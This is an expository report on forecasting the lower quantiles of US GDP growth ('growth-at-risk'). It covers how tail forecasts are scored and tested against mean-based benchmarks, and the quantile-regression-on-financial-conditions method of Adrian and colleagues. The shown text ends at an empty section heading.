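# Forecasting the quantiles of GDP growth: do tail forecasts add information to a mean forecast?

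## What a quantile forecast says that a mean forecast does not

A quantile forecast of GDP growth is a number that growth should fall below with a chosen probability. If the 5% quantile forecast for next year is −1.3%, the forecaster sees a one-in-twenty chance of growth worse than that. A mean forecast is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and it does not show how far from that average growth might land. Since about 2016 economists have estimated low quantiles of growth alongside the central forecast, usually from indicators of financial stress. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues noted in *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020) that policy institutions in many countries, including the International Monetary Fund, had taken up the method to monitor risks. Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary (2026), at the Federal Reserve Board, applied it in *Transmission Growth-at-Risk*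 to the effect of foreign financial vulnerabilities on US growth prospects.

Economists disagree about how much a forecast of the low quantile adds to a mean forecast. When the outlook worsens, the mean forecast falls and the 5% quantile normally falls with it. A forecaster could therefore produce a tail forecast that drops before slumps by subtracting a fixed margin from the mean forecast, without modeling the tail separately.

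### Growth rates, horizons and tails

Studies of US growth use real (inflation-adjusted) GDP, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter. BEA reports quarterly changes at annual rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters. The formula is 100·[(GDP this quarter / GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1]. In BEA's own example, GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, which is 1.0% at a quarterly rate and 4.0% at an annual rate. Annualising magnifies declines in the same way, so a 0.5% fall in one quarter is reported as roughly −2%.

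Forecasters usually target average annualised growth over the next h quarters. With h = 1 the target is next quarter's growth, and with h = 4 it is growth over the coming year. Lin and Song (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions*, compute the one-year target as the plain average of the next four quarterly rates, leaving out the current quarter. Averaging evens out some of the quarterly noise, so a 5% quantile for one quarter is not comparable with a 5% quantile for a year. Successive four-quarter windows also share three quarters, so one very bad quarter enters four of them.

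Let Y be growth over the chosen horizon and x be what the forecaster knows today. The conditional distribution describes how likely the possible values of Y are, given x. Its τ-quantile, Q(τ|x), is the value that satisfies P(Y ≤ Q(τ|x) | x) = τ. Growth-at-risk is a low conditional quantile, usually at 5% or 10%. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, define it as conditional growth at the lower 5th percentile. *Words Matter* (2025), a paper on forecasting with corporate texts, points out that the name imitates value-at-risk, the measure that banks apply to trading losses.

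A quantile is a threshold, and two distributions with the same 5% quantile can differ greatly below it. Expected shortfall measures that region. It is average growth in the cases where growth falls below the chosen quantile, or, for a tail probability π, the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to π:

ES(π|x) = (1/π) ∫₀^π Q(τ|x) dτ

*Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses "growth at risk" to mean expected shortfall. In this report, the phrase always means the quantile.

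### Location, spread and shape

A simple decomposition shows where movements in a quantile can come from:

Q(τ|x) = μ(x) + σ(x)·q(τ)

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the conditional mean and conditional standard deviation, and q(τ) is the τ-quantile of the forecast error, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. If errors are normal, q(0.05) is −1.645 and q(0.95) is +1.645.

Suppose first that x moves only the mean, which is called a location shift. Then σ is constant, and each quantile equals the mean forecast plus its own constant. A forecaster can calculate the 5% quantile by subtracting a fixed amount, estimated from past forecast errors, from the mean forecast. A predictor then improves the tail forecast only by improving the mean forecast.

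In a location-scale model, x affects the spread as well as the mean. Suppose μ = a + bx and σ = c + dx, where x measures financial stress, so b is negative and d is positive. The slope of the τ-quantile with respect to x is b + d·q(τ), where q(τ) is the τ-quantile of the standardized error. In the lower tail, q(τ) is negative, so both terms are negative. In the upper tail, the terms have opposite signs, and they cancel where q(τ) = −b/d. Symmetric errors can therefore produce the steep lower quantiles and flat upper quantiles that *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) made famous.

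The remaining possibility is that the shape of the distribution changes with x, so the standardised quantile q(τ) becomes q(τ|x). In bad times, for example, errors might be more skewed to the left, or extreme values more common. A forecast of the mean and standard deviation misses such changes. Many economists therefore fit a skewed t-distribution, which has separate parameters for location, scale, skew and the fatness of the tails. But *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) points out that using such a distribution to extend linear quantile regressions into the far tail implicitly assumes that the tail exponent, the rate at which worse outcomes become rarer, is the same in every state of the economy.

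The three forecasts below illustrate the difference between these cases. All three have normal errors, and all figures are in percentage points of annualised growth.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Expected shortfall (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 2 | 2 | −1.3 | 5.3 | −2.1 |
| Lower mean | −1 | 2 | −4.3 | 2.3 | −5.1 |
| Lower mean, wider spread | −1 | 3 | −5.9 | 3.9 | −7.2 |

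Between the first row and the second, the mean and the 5% quantile both drop by 3 points, so a mean forecast with a constant error band would capture the whole fall in the quantile. Between the second row and the third, the mean stays the same but the spread widens, and the 5% quantile drops by a further 1.6 points. A mean forecast alone would miss this drop. The change in the mean therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total fall of 4.6 points, and the change in the spread accounts for the other third. A mean-based benchmark whose error band widens at the right time would capture both parts. It would miss part of the fall only if the errors also became skewed. For example, if q(0.05) went from −1.645 to −1.9, the 5% quantile would fall further to −6.7, and the change in the shape of the distribution would account for the last 0.8 points.

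Missing the change in spread would still distort the tail forecast. A forecaster who kept the old standard deviation of 2 in the third situation would put the 5% quantile at −4.3, but growth would fall below that about 14% of the time. Growth-at-risk also differs from the probability of a contraction, which is 16% in the first situation, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The probability falls from the second to the third because a wider spread around a negative mean puts more outcomes above zero, even as it makes the worst ones worse.

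Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, use a similar example to clear up a confusion about asymmetry. Their normal distribution goes from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean −2 and standard deviation 2. The 5% quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. The distribution is symmetric on each date, but pooling many such dates produces a long left tail because the low means come with the wide spreads. A left-skewed history of GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that the risks around any particular forecast are skewed.

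### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the US evidence concerns one predictor, the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI). According to the Chicago Fed's *National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* page, the index is a weekly weighted average of 105 measures of financial activity, covering money markets, debt and equity markets, and both traditional and "shadow" banking. It is a factor, a single series that summarises the common movement of many. The Chicago Fed scales it to have mean zero and standard deviation one over a sample going back to 1971, and positive values indicate tighter conditions than average. The index was −0.506 in early June 2026, according to FRED's *Chicago Fed National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)*, the St. Louis Fed's copy of the series, so conditions were looser than average.

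If a predictor such as the NFCI only shifts the location of the growth distribution, its slope is the same at every quantile and equals the ordinary least squares (OLS) slope for the mean. Lin and Song tested this on US data from 1971 to 2025, controlling for current growth. For growth one quarter ahead, they rejected a zero NFCI slope over the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile (p = 0.02), but they could not reject the OLS slope of −1.255, either over that range (p = 0.13) or in the lower tail alone. For the four-quarter average, they again could not reject the OLS slope, −0.601, over the same range. They did reject it in the lower tail, from the 5% to the 30% quantile (p = 0.006), and also rejected it there when they ended the sample before 2020.

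The one-quarter data are consistent with a location shift, although failing to reject one does not prove it. The four-quarter data suggest that something besides the mean moves the lower tail. But that test ignores the uncertainty in estimating the OLS slope, and a different slope common to all quantiles might still fit the lower tail. More importantly, a lower-tail slope that differs from the OLS slope in sample does not necessarily improve forecasts out of sample.

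A conditional quantile forecast can beat the historical quantile even if it adds no information to a mean forecast. The historical quantile is a single number computed from past growth, with no predictors. Forecasters compare the two quantile forecasts with tick loss, an asymmetric error measure that is smallest on average for the true quantile. Suppose an economy spends half its quarters in the state described by the first row of the table and half in the state described by the second, so that only the mean changes. Its historical 5% quantile would be about −3.6. Growth would fall below that level in roughly one weak quarter out of ten and almost never in a strong one. A forecaster who knew the current state would beat the historical quantile by subtracting 3.3 points from the mean forecast.

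The most important test of tail forecasting is whether a quantile forecast beats a good mean forecast with an error band. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues argue that the policy value of growth-at-risk depends on whether anything other than the mean is predictable out of sample, and on whether economists can estimate those other features with some precision. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts use the same data. If the quantile model uses financial data and the mean forecast uses only past growth, a win for the quantile model may just mean that financial data help to forecast the mean. The choice of band matters too. If the quantile forecast beats a constant band, that is evidence that spread or shape is predictable. Beating a band that already widens and narrows with conditions is much harder, and would suggest that shape is predictable, or at least that the quantile model estimates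 the spread better.

### Few slumps and moving data

Answering any of these questions requires observations in the tail, which are scarce. Lin and Song's one-quarter sample has 219 quarters, of which about 11 should lie below a correct 5% quantile. Their four-quarter sample has 216 overlapping windows but only 54 separate years, so fewer than three separate years should fall in the tail. Bad quarters also cluster in recessions, which further reduces the number of independent episodes. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues added twelve other advanced economies to the US data partly to have more than a few recessions to study.

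Small samples reduce the accuracy of extreme quantile estimates more than that of mean estimates. Carriero and colleagues warn of biased coefficients and difficult inference. They also found cases in which estimated quantiles crossed, which true quantiles cannot do, since the 5% quantile cannot lie above the 10% quantile. A model of the mean and spread uses all 219 quarters to estimate its 5% quantile, but it must assume a shape for the distribution, and the few tail observations are a weak check on that assumption.

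The data also change after they are first published. BEA releases advance, second and third estimates of each quarter's GDP over three consecutive months (*Quick Guide*, 2020), and it revises the figures again later. Economists therefore distinguish the current data from a real-time vintage, which is the data as published on some past date. A test that uses current data to simulate a forecast made in 2007 gives the model information nobody had in 2007. Researchers often run such tests because the old vintages are missing or hard to assemble. Adrian and colleagues stated that their out-of-sample exercise used final revised data.

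The NFCI poses a deeper problem because the Chicago Fed re-estimates the index's history as new data arrive. The change can be trivial, as when the FRED figure for the week ending 16 January 2026 moved from −0.590 on 22 January to −0.560 by 4 February. But in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, Amburgey and McCracken (2022) document a large change for 2 June 2000, from their real-time estimate of 0.51, clearly tighter than average, to −0.06 in the 2021 version of the index. They explain that some series for the latest weeks are not yet available or final, new series enter the index over time, and the parameters of the underlying model shift as the sample grows. A few components, such as the ratio of corporate debt to GDP, contain GDP itself, so a revised index can introduce look-ahead bias by including later information about the variable the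 forecaster is trying to predict.

Revised data do not always make the index look like a better predictor. Between 1988 and 2021, the real-time NFCI had a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the revised version, and the correlation between the two was 0.88. The revised series is smoother, and Amburgey and McCracken suggest that the smoothing can remove part of the signal before a recession. Checking this requires vintages of the index, and the official ones begin only in May 2011, after the financial crisis. For the earlier years, they rebuilt 1,220 weekly vintages, starting in January 1988, from 92 of the 105 component series. The first vintage contains only 45 series.

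## How quantile forecasts are scored and compared

Forecasters never observe the true 5% quantile of GDP growth. They observe only one growth rate per quarter, which usually lies above both good and mediocre forecasts of that quantile. They therefore average a loss over many quarters, and they need a loss whose average is smallest when the forecast equals the true quantile. Squared error is unsuitable because the forecast that minimises it is the mean.

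### Tick loss

Let q be the forecast of the τ-quantile, y the growth that follows, and u = y − q. Tick loss is

ρ(u) = u(τ − 1{u<0})

where 1{u<0} equals one if growth falls below the forecast and zero otherwise. Take a 5% forecast of −2. If growth turns out to be +3, u is 5 and the loss is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If growth is −5, u is −3 and the loss is −3 × (0.05 − 1) = 2.85. A point of growth below the forecast costs 19 times as much as a point above it.

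This asymmetry makes the true quantile the best forecast. If growth has density f and distribution function F, the expected loss is

E[ρ] = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^q (q − y) f(y) dy

and its derivative with respect to q is −τ[1 − F(q)] + (1 − τ)F(q), which simplifies to F(q) − τ. Raising a 5% forecast slightly saves 0.05 per point whenever growth ends up above it and costs 0.95 per point whenever growth ends up below. The two effects balance when the probability of ending up below is exactly 5%. The second derivative is f(q), which is never negative, so the balance point is a minimum.

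Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly consistent, and they call a quantity elicitable if such a loss exists for it (*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, 2026). Tick loss is one of a family of consistent losses for a quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the whole family as (1{y≤q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)) for any increasing function g, and tick loss is the member with g(y) = y. The true quantile minimises the expected value of every loss in the family, but different losses can rank two imperfect forecasts differently (Bauer, 2025, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*), so a ranking by tick loss depends partly on the convention of using that loss.

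Even a perfect quantile forecast has a positive expected tick loss, equal to τ times the gap between the mean and the expected shortfall. With normal errors and τ = 0.05, this is about 0.10 standard deviations. Average tick loss is therefore higher in volatile decades even when the forecasts are equally good, and it means little unless compared with the loss of another forecast for the same quarters.

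The out-of-sample quantile R² makes that comparison. It adapts a measure of fit from Koenker and Machado (1999), in *Goodness of Fit and Related Inference Processes for Quantile Regression*:

R²(τ) = 1 − (sum of the model's tick losses) / (sum of the benchmark's tick losses)

In the original, in-sample version, the benchmark is a quantile regression with only a constant, and R² cannot be negative because setting the larger model's slopes to zero would reproduce the benchmark. Out of sample, the forecaster estimates both models on past data only. A negative value is then common, and it means the predictors have added more noise than signal. *Words Matter* reports a similar measure, a "quantile skill score" relative to a benchmark, with models re-estimated on rolling windows of 80 quarters.

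### Scores for distributions and for expected shortfall

A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution needs a score for all of it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution gets the best expected score by reporting that distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is proper and follows directly from tick loss:

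CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − Q(τ)) dτ

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the quantile score over all quantile levels with equal weight, which makes it a poor measure of tail performance. For a correct normal forecast, the quantiles below 10% contribute only about 3.5% of the expected score. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) adds a weight inside the integral to emphasise the tails or the centre, and the score remains proper. But with a left-tail weight of (1 − τ)², where τ is the quantile level, the share from quantiles below 10% rises only to about 10%, so a model can get a better "left-tail" score mainly by doing better near the median.

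The log predictive score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the growth rate that occurred. Under a normal forecast, the log score worsens with the square of the miss, while tick loss rises only in proportion to the miss. Suppose the forecast is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and growth is −10. The log score is then −19.6, compared with an average of −2.1 if the forecast is right, and this one quarter lowers the average over 140 quarters by about 0.12. A comparison by log score over a period that includes 2020 may therefore depend heavily on one or two quarters.

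Gneiting and Ranjan note that multiplying the log score by a tail weight lets a forecaster improve the score by reporting something other than their true belief. The censored likelihood score avoids this by using the full density below a threshold and only the total probability above it. It is one of several proper tail scores that *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* derives from a general censoring method.

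Expected shortfall has no consistent loss of its own. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way round this by scoring it together with the quantile. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give the family of joint losses. For a quantile forecast q and a shortfall forecast s, one of their suggested choices reduces to

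L(q, s; y) = ρ_τ(y − q) + exp(s)·[s − q + 1{y≤q}(q − y)/τ − 1]

The first term is ordinary tick loss. If q is the true quantile, the expected value of the second term is smallest when s equals the expected shortfall, which is q minus the average depth of the breaches. With the joint loss, one cannot tell whether a good score is due to the quantile forecast or the expected shortfall forecast. Economists have used expected shortfall backtests on growth forecasts for the G7.

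### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Coverage is easier to explain to a policymaker than tick loss. A forecaster checks whether growth fell below the 5% forecast in close to 5% of quarters. The probability integral transform (PIT) extends this check to every quantile. It is the forecast distribution function evaluated at the outcome, p = F(y), so an outcome at the forecast's 20% quantile has a PIT of 0.2. If the forecasts are right, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Growth-at-risk studies commonly plot the share of PITs below each τ against τ, and the plot should lie close to the 45-degree line (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

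A poor forecast can pass all of these checks. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution 10,000 times, and each time drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both had flat PIT histograms, and so did two other forecasters whose individual forecasts were deliberately wrong. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should look for the sharpest (most concentrated) distributions among those that are calibrated.

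Fissler and colleagues used the same set-up to run tests with 250 observations. A standard coverage test for the 1% quantile accepted the informed forecasts in 89% of simulations. It also accepted the uninformed forecasts, although a better model was available. A direct comparison of losses, by contrast, found the informed 1% forecasts significantly better in 88% of simulations. Fissler and colleagues add that any traditional backtest shares the coverage test's weakness, because it checks a forecast only against the information used to make it.

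Conditional coverage is stricter because it requires the probability of a breach to be 5% given whatever the forecaster knew at the time, not just on average. The historical quantile fails this requirement whenever breaches are more common in weak quarters than in strong ones. *Quantile-Covariance Three-Pass Regression Filter* (Chavez-Lopez and Lee, 2025) builds on the result that a quantile varies with a predictor only if the predictor helps forecast when growth will breach the historical quantile. A predictor that moves only the mean also helps forecast these breaches.

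Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, test a weaker condition, autocalibration, over several horizons and quantiles at once. They run a quantile regression of the outcome on the forecast, which should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one if the forecast is autocalibrated. The test can detect a model whose 5% forecasts vary too much, for example from −1 to −8 when −1 to −4 would be right. A constant forecast equal to the true historical quantile would also satisfy autocalibration, so Fosten and colleagues extend the test to include outside information.

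Researchers can also correct coverage after estimating the quantiles. *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts quantiles using past errors, and finds the largest improvements at extreme quantiles, where standard methods are worst calibrated. The formal guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of observations carries no information. Quarterly growth fits this assumption badly because it includes recessions and calm decades. Better calibration also doesn't necessarily improve predictions of when a slump will come.

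### Separating tail information from a better mean

In the simulation by Fissler and colleagues, the variance and shape of the distribution never changed, so the informed forecaster won by a wide margin on the 1% quantile while knowing only the mean.

Two imaginary economies illustrate how much of a gain in tick loss can come from the mean alone. In both, mean growth is 2 in half the quarters and −1 in the other half, and errors are normal. The standard deviation of the errors is always 2 in one economy, but rises to 3 in the weak quarters in the other. The table gives the expected tick loss of three forecasts of the 5% quantile. The constant band uses a fixed margin that gives correct coverage over all quarters.

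| 5% forecast | Only the mean changes | Mean and spread change |
|---|---|---|
| Historical quantile | 0.251 | 0.338 |
| True mean, constant band | 0.206 | 0.271 |
| True conditional quantile | 0.206 | 0.258 |

In the first economy, the true conditional quantile has an R² of 18% against the historical quantile. All of this gain comes from predicting the mean, since a mean forecast with a constant band does equally well. In the second economy, where the standard deviation rises by half in every weak quarter, the R² is 24%, but more than four fifths of that gain still comes from the mean. Against the mean forecast with a constant band, the R² is only 5%. Citing the 24% as evidence of predictable tail risk would therefore overstate the case about fivefold.

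To test whether a quantile model adds information about the tails, the benchmark should be a mean forecast that uses the same predictors, with a band based on its past errors. The band should use the empirical quantiles of those errors rather than 1.645 standard deviations, which assumes the errors are normal. Otherwise, the quantile model may score better because growth errors are always fat-tailed or skewed, which it can capture without any information from the predictors.

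Testing for information beyond a predictable spread requires a benchmark whose forecast band changes over time. A common choice is GARCH, a model in which the error variance depends on its own recent level and on the size of recent errors. *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compares quantile regressions with GARCH forecasts for 24 OECD countries. A quantile model may contain tail information and still fail to beat the benchmark, because estimating the extra slopes adds noise that can outweigh a small real gain.

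### Testing a difference in accuracy

Suppose one model has a lower average tick loss than another. Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test of whether the gap is more than luck in 1995. For each quarter, compute the difference d between the two losses, average it, and divide by the standard error of the average:

t = d̄ / se(d̄)

If the models are equally accurate, t is approximately standard normal in large samples, so we reject equal accuracy at the 5% level when t is beyond ±1.96. The same test applies to tick loss, the CRPS, the log score and the joint loss. Growth forecasts differ from the test's standard conditions in two ways.

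Multi-quarter targets overlap, so successive values of d are correlated. If the autocorrelation of d for four-quarter growth equals the share of quarters that two targets have in common, it is 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 at lags of one, two and three quarters. The variance of the average is then 1 + 2(3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4 times what it would be for independent data, so a standard error that ignores the overlap is half as large as it should be. Researchers use standard errors that allow for autocorrelation, but they must estimate them from the same few slumps. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, reduce the problem by forecasting growth in the single quarter one year ahead instead of cumulative growth over the year. They report similar results with cumulative growth.

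A subtler difficulty arises when one model nests another, meaning that it contains the same predictors and some more. If the extra predictors are worthless, the two forecasts become identical as the estimation sample grows. Then d shrinks to zero in every quarter, and t is a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, which need not follow the normal distribution. The most important comparison for tail forecasting involves nested models. A linear quantile regression contains a pure location shift as a special case, so if only the mean is predictable, it makes the same forecast as the mean-based benchmark with a constant band. Corradi and colleagues note that econometricians had developed tests for nested models of the conditional mean but not for quantiles. Amburgey and McCracken have developed a test of equal tick loss between nested quantile regressions for data subject to revision.

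Tests also differ in the hypothesis they address. Some compare the models at their true parameter values, which suits an economist who wants to know whether the NFCI contains information about the tail. Others, following Giacomini and White, compare the forecasts as estimated, including estimation error, which suits a central bank choosing a model for next quarter. The two kinds of test can give different results and both be correct, because a predictor can contain real information and still make the estimated forecast worse.

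Corradi and colleagues compare models by conditional coverage instead of tick loss. They estimate each quantile model on an early part of the sample. For each later date, they estimate how often growth fell below the model's forecast when the predictors had values similar to that date's, subtract the nominal τ, and square the difference. The model with the smaller average squared error has better conditional coverage. They use a bootstrap to compute critical values for the comparison, including for nested models.

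Each model's coverage has to be tested conditional on the predictors used by both models. A model built on an irrelevant predictor has perfect coverage conditional on that predictor, so testing each model only on its own predictors would make a useless model look flawless. Corradi and colleagues also concede that comparing models by coverage has a weakness at extreme quantiles. A model that forecast a 5% quantile of −50 in every quarter would have coverage of about zero, only five percentage points from the target, but its tick loss would be very large.

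### What 140 quarters can show

In an evaluation sample of 140 quarters (35 years), growth should fall below a correct 5% quantile forecast about seven times. Even if quarters were independent, the count would be between 3 and 12 in about 95% of such samples. If growth instead fell below the forecast 8% of the time, the count would still be in that range in about two samples out of three.

Comparisons by tick loss are not much better when the forecasts are close. Suppose growth is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and one forecast of the 5% quantile is correct while a rival is half a point too high. In about 92% of quarters growth lies above both forecasts, and the rival's loss is 0.025 lower. In 5% of quarters growth lies below both, and the rival's loss is 0.475 higher. The correct forecast has the lower expected loss, but by less than 4%. Over 140 independent quarters the expected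 t-statistic is about 0.7, and the rival has the lower average loss in roughly a quarter of samples. An expected t-statistic of 2 would require about 1,000 quarters, or 250 years.

Bauer found the same mechanism in simulations of daily financial returns. Returns followed a fat-tailed Student's t distribution, and the Diebold–Mariano test compared the correct quantile with that of a normal distribution. At the 5% quantile, the test favoured the correct model in 11% of simulations with 251 observations and in 26% with 2,500. At the 10% quantile, the figures were 18% and 77%. At the 1% quantile, with 251 observations and changing volatility, the test significantly favoured the wrong model more often (10% of simulations) than the correct one (0.5%).

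Bauer also found that scoring the quantile and the expected shortfall jointly can raise power, because the joint loss uses how far outcomes fall below the forecast quantile. At the 5% level, joint scoring raised power from 26% to 78% with 2,500 observations, but only from 11% to 14% with 251. Even 251 observations would require 63 years of quarterly GDP data, so growth researchers can expect little gain in power from joint scoring.

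Large differences are easier to detect, although the choice of test matters. Corradi and colleagues simulated a target in which one predictor accounted for half the variance, and compared a model that used it with a model that used an irrelevant one. At the 10% quantile, with 120 evaluation periods, their test, which is based on conditional coverage, rejected equal accuracy in about 10% of simulations, no more often than its nominal error rate. The rejection rate was 28% with 240 periods and 65% with 480. Fissler and colleagues ran a simulation with the same signal-to-noise ratio and 250 observations, in which a comparison of tick losses succeeded 88% of the time at the more extreme 1% quantile. Their forecasters knew the true parameters, which raises the success rate, but the gap suggests that tests based on conditional coverage have much less power. Corradi and colleagues recovered much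 of that power by testing the 10%, 20% and 30% quantiles together, which gave a rejection rate of 59% with 120 periods.

Readers should keep these numbers in mind when a growth-at-risk paper reports "no significant difference". Fissler and colleagues stress that the choice of null hypothesis determines where the burden of proof falls. With 140 quarters of data, a test will usually fail to reject the null that the quantile model is no better than a mean-based benchmark, and will also usually fail to reject the null that it is at least as good.

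Corradi and colleagues compared the NFCI with stock market volatility as a predictor of three lower quantiles, using US data from 1971 to early 2023. For GDP growth, with 120 quarters for evaluation, they found no significant difference at any of the three quantiles. They then replaced GDP with industrial production, which is monthly and gave them 360 evaluation periods. One quarter ahead, the volatility model had better conditional coverage over the three quantiles together, with a p-value of about 0.05. When they added more competing models to the test, the p-value rose to about 0.11, so the evidence against the NFCI model is suggestive at most. They suggest that quarterly samples may be too short for growth-at-risk studies to show that a new model is better.

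## Quantile regression on financial conditions

Most growth-at-risk studies use or modify the method of *Vulnerable Growth*, which Adrian and colleagues circulated at the New York Fed in 2016 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019. *Vulnerable Growth* first estimates a few quantiles of future growth, each with its own quantile regression. It then fits a smooth distribution to those quantiles, which can be used to calculate expected shortfall and the probability that growth falls below any given rate.

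### A separate equation for each quantile

The target y is average annualised growth over the next one or four quarters. The predictors are growth in the current quarter, g, and the NFCI, averaged over the weeks of the quarter. Each quantile is a linear function of the two:

Q(τ|g, NFCI) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)·g + β₂(τ)·NFCI

The estimates are the three coefficients with the smallest total tick loss over the sample:

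β̂(τ) = argmin Σₜ ρ_τ(yₜ₊ₕ − β₀ − β₁gₜ − β₂NFCIₜ)

The coefficient β₂(0.05) is the change in the 5% quantile, in percentage points, when the NFCI rises by one unit and current growth stays the same. OLS estimates one such slope, for the mean, while quantile regression estimates a separate slope for each τ, and these slopes can differ. The method assumes that every quantile is linear in the predictors, but it assumes no particular distribution for the errors.

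The data run from 1973 to 2015, which leaves 171 observations for the one-quarter regression. With three coefficients, the fitted 5% equation normally passes exactly through three of those observations and leaves between six and eight below it. Growth in a quarter already below the fitted quantile could have been ten points lower without changing the estimates. This protects the regression against a single extreme quarter, but it also means that the slope depends on a handful of quarters and on which side of the fitted quantile they fall.

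### The skewed t-distribution

Four estimated quantiles do not make a distribution, and they contain no information about growth below the lowest of them. Adrian and colleagues therefore fit a skewed t-distribution, which Azzalini and Capitanio developed in 2003. With z = (y − μ)/σ, its density is

f(y; μ, σ, α, ν) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T(αz·√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1)

where t and T are the density and distribution function of Student's t. The location μ moves the whole density left or right, and the scale σ stretches it. The degrees of freedom ν control the fatness of the tails: low values make extreme growth rates more common. The shape α controls the skew, and a negative value lengthens the left tail. If α is zero the density is an ordinary symmetric t, and if ν is also infinite it is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

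When α is not zero, μ is not the mean. With μ = 2, σ = 3, α = −2 and ν infinite, mean growth is −0.1. A chart of the fitted location over time can therefore look quite different from one of the mean forecast.

For each quarter, Adrian and colleagues choose the four parameters that bring the quantiles of the skewed t, F⁻¹, as close as possible to the regression quantiles:

min Σ_τ [Q̂(τ|x) − F⁻¹(τ; μ, σ, α, ν)]², with τ = 0.05, 0.25, 0.75, 0.95

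The skewed t has four parameters and is fitted to four quantiles, so no quantile is left over to test whether its shape is suitable. Everything below the 5% quantile, including the expected shortfall, is extrapolated from that shape.

### A lower mean and a wider spread

Adrian and colleagues found that the NFCI slope is much steeper in the lower tail than in the upper one. They plot the slopes but don't tabulate them. The slopes on current growth are about the same at every quantile, so a change in current growth shifts the whole distribution roughly equally. Adding current growth to the regression hardly changes the NFCI slopes.

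Estimated quantile slopes would differ by chance even if the true slopes were all equal. To measure how much, Adrian and colleagues estimated a vector autoregression, a linear model in which growth and the NFCI each depend on four past values of both, with normal errors of constant variance. In this model, a predictor moves every quantile of growth equally. They simulated 1,000 samples from it and compared the quantile slopes estimated from the actual data with the simulated range. At both ends of the distribution, the NFCI slopes from the actual data differed from the OLS slope at the 10% significance level.

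That result is evidence against a linear model with constant normal errors, but it does not show what is wrong with the model. A spread that widens with the NFCI would produce the same rejection even if the errors were symmetric. Fat-tailed errors with a constant spread could also make rejections too frequent, because they make the estimated tail slopes noisier than they are in the simulations. Several economists have since tested the difference between slopes in other ways, with weaker results.

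When financial conditions tighten, the fitted median falls and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles) widens. The two changes roughly cancel in the upper tail, so the 95% quantile hardly moves while the 5% quantile varies widely.

Adrian and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a fall in the conditional mean and a rise in conditional volatility. In the paper, they add that location and scale account for most of the movement in the fitted distribution, and that the scale follows the NFCI most closely. The shape and the degrees of freedom are relatively stable and correlate little with either predictor. Their parameter estimates support a location-scale model better than one in which the NFCI changes the shape, although they describe the recession distributions as left-skewed.

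They also tested that simpler model directly. They estimated a normal distribution in which the mean and the logarithm of the variance are both linear in growth and the NFCI:

yₜ₊₁ = γ₀ + γ₁xₜ + σₜεₜ₊₁,  ln σₜ² = δ₀ + δ₁xₜ

This model reproduced the volatile lower quantile and the stable upper one, although its errors are symmetric. Its out-of-sample density scores were slightly lower than those of the quantile method. A kernel estimator, which does not require the quantiles to be linear, gave the same overall pattern, but the left tail moved more smoothly.

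*Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* fits a related model to the same data as a basis for simulations. The model is a skewed t distribution whose parameters depend directly on growth and the NFCI. For a one-unit rise in the NFCI, the location falls by 1.68 points one quarter ahead and by 0.29 points one year ahead. The scale rises by 55% and 25% at the same horizons, and the shape parameter falls by 1.22 and 0.67, which tilts the density to the left. The paper gives no standard errors for these coefficients, so the change in shape may be noise.

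When Adrian and colleagues replaced the NFCI with single indicators, the quantiles of GDP growth responded most to stock market volatility, less to the gap between long and short interest rates, and very little to the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds.

### Scores and calibration out of sample

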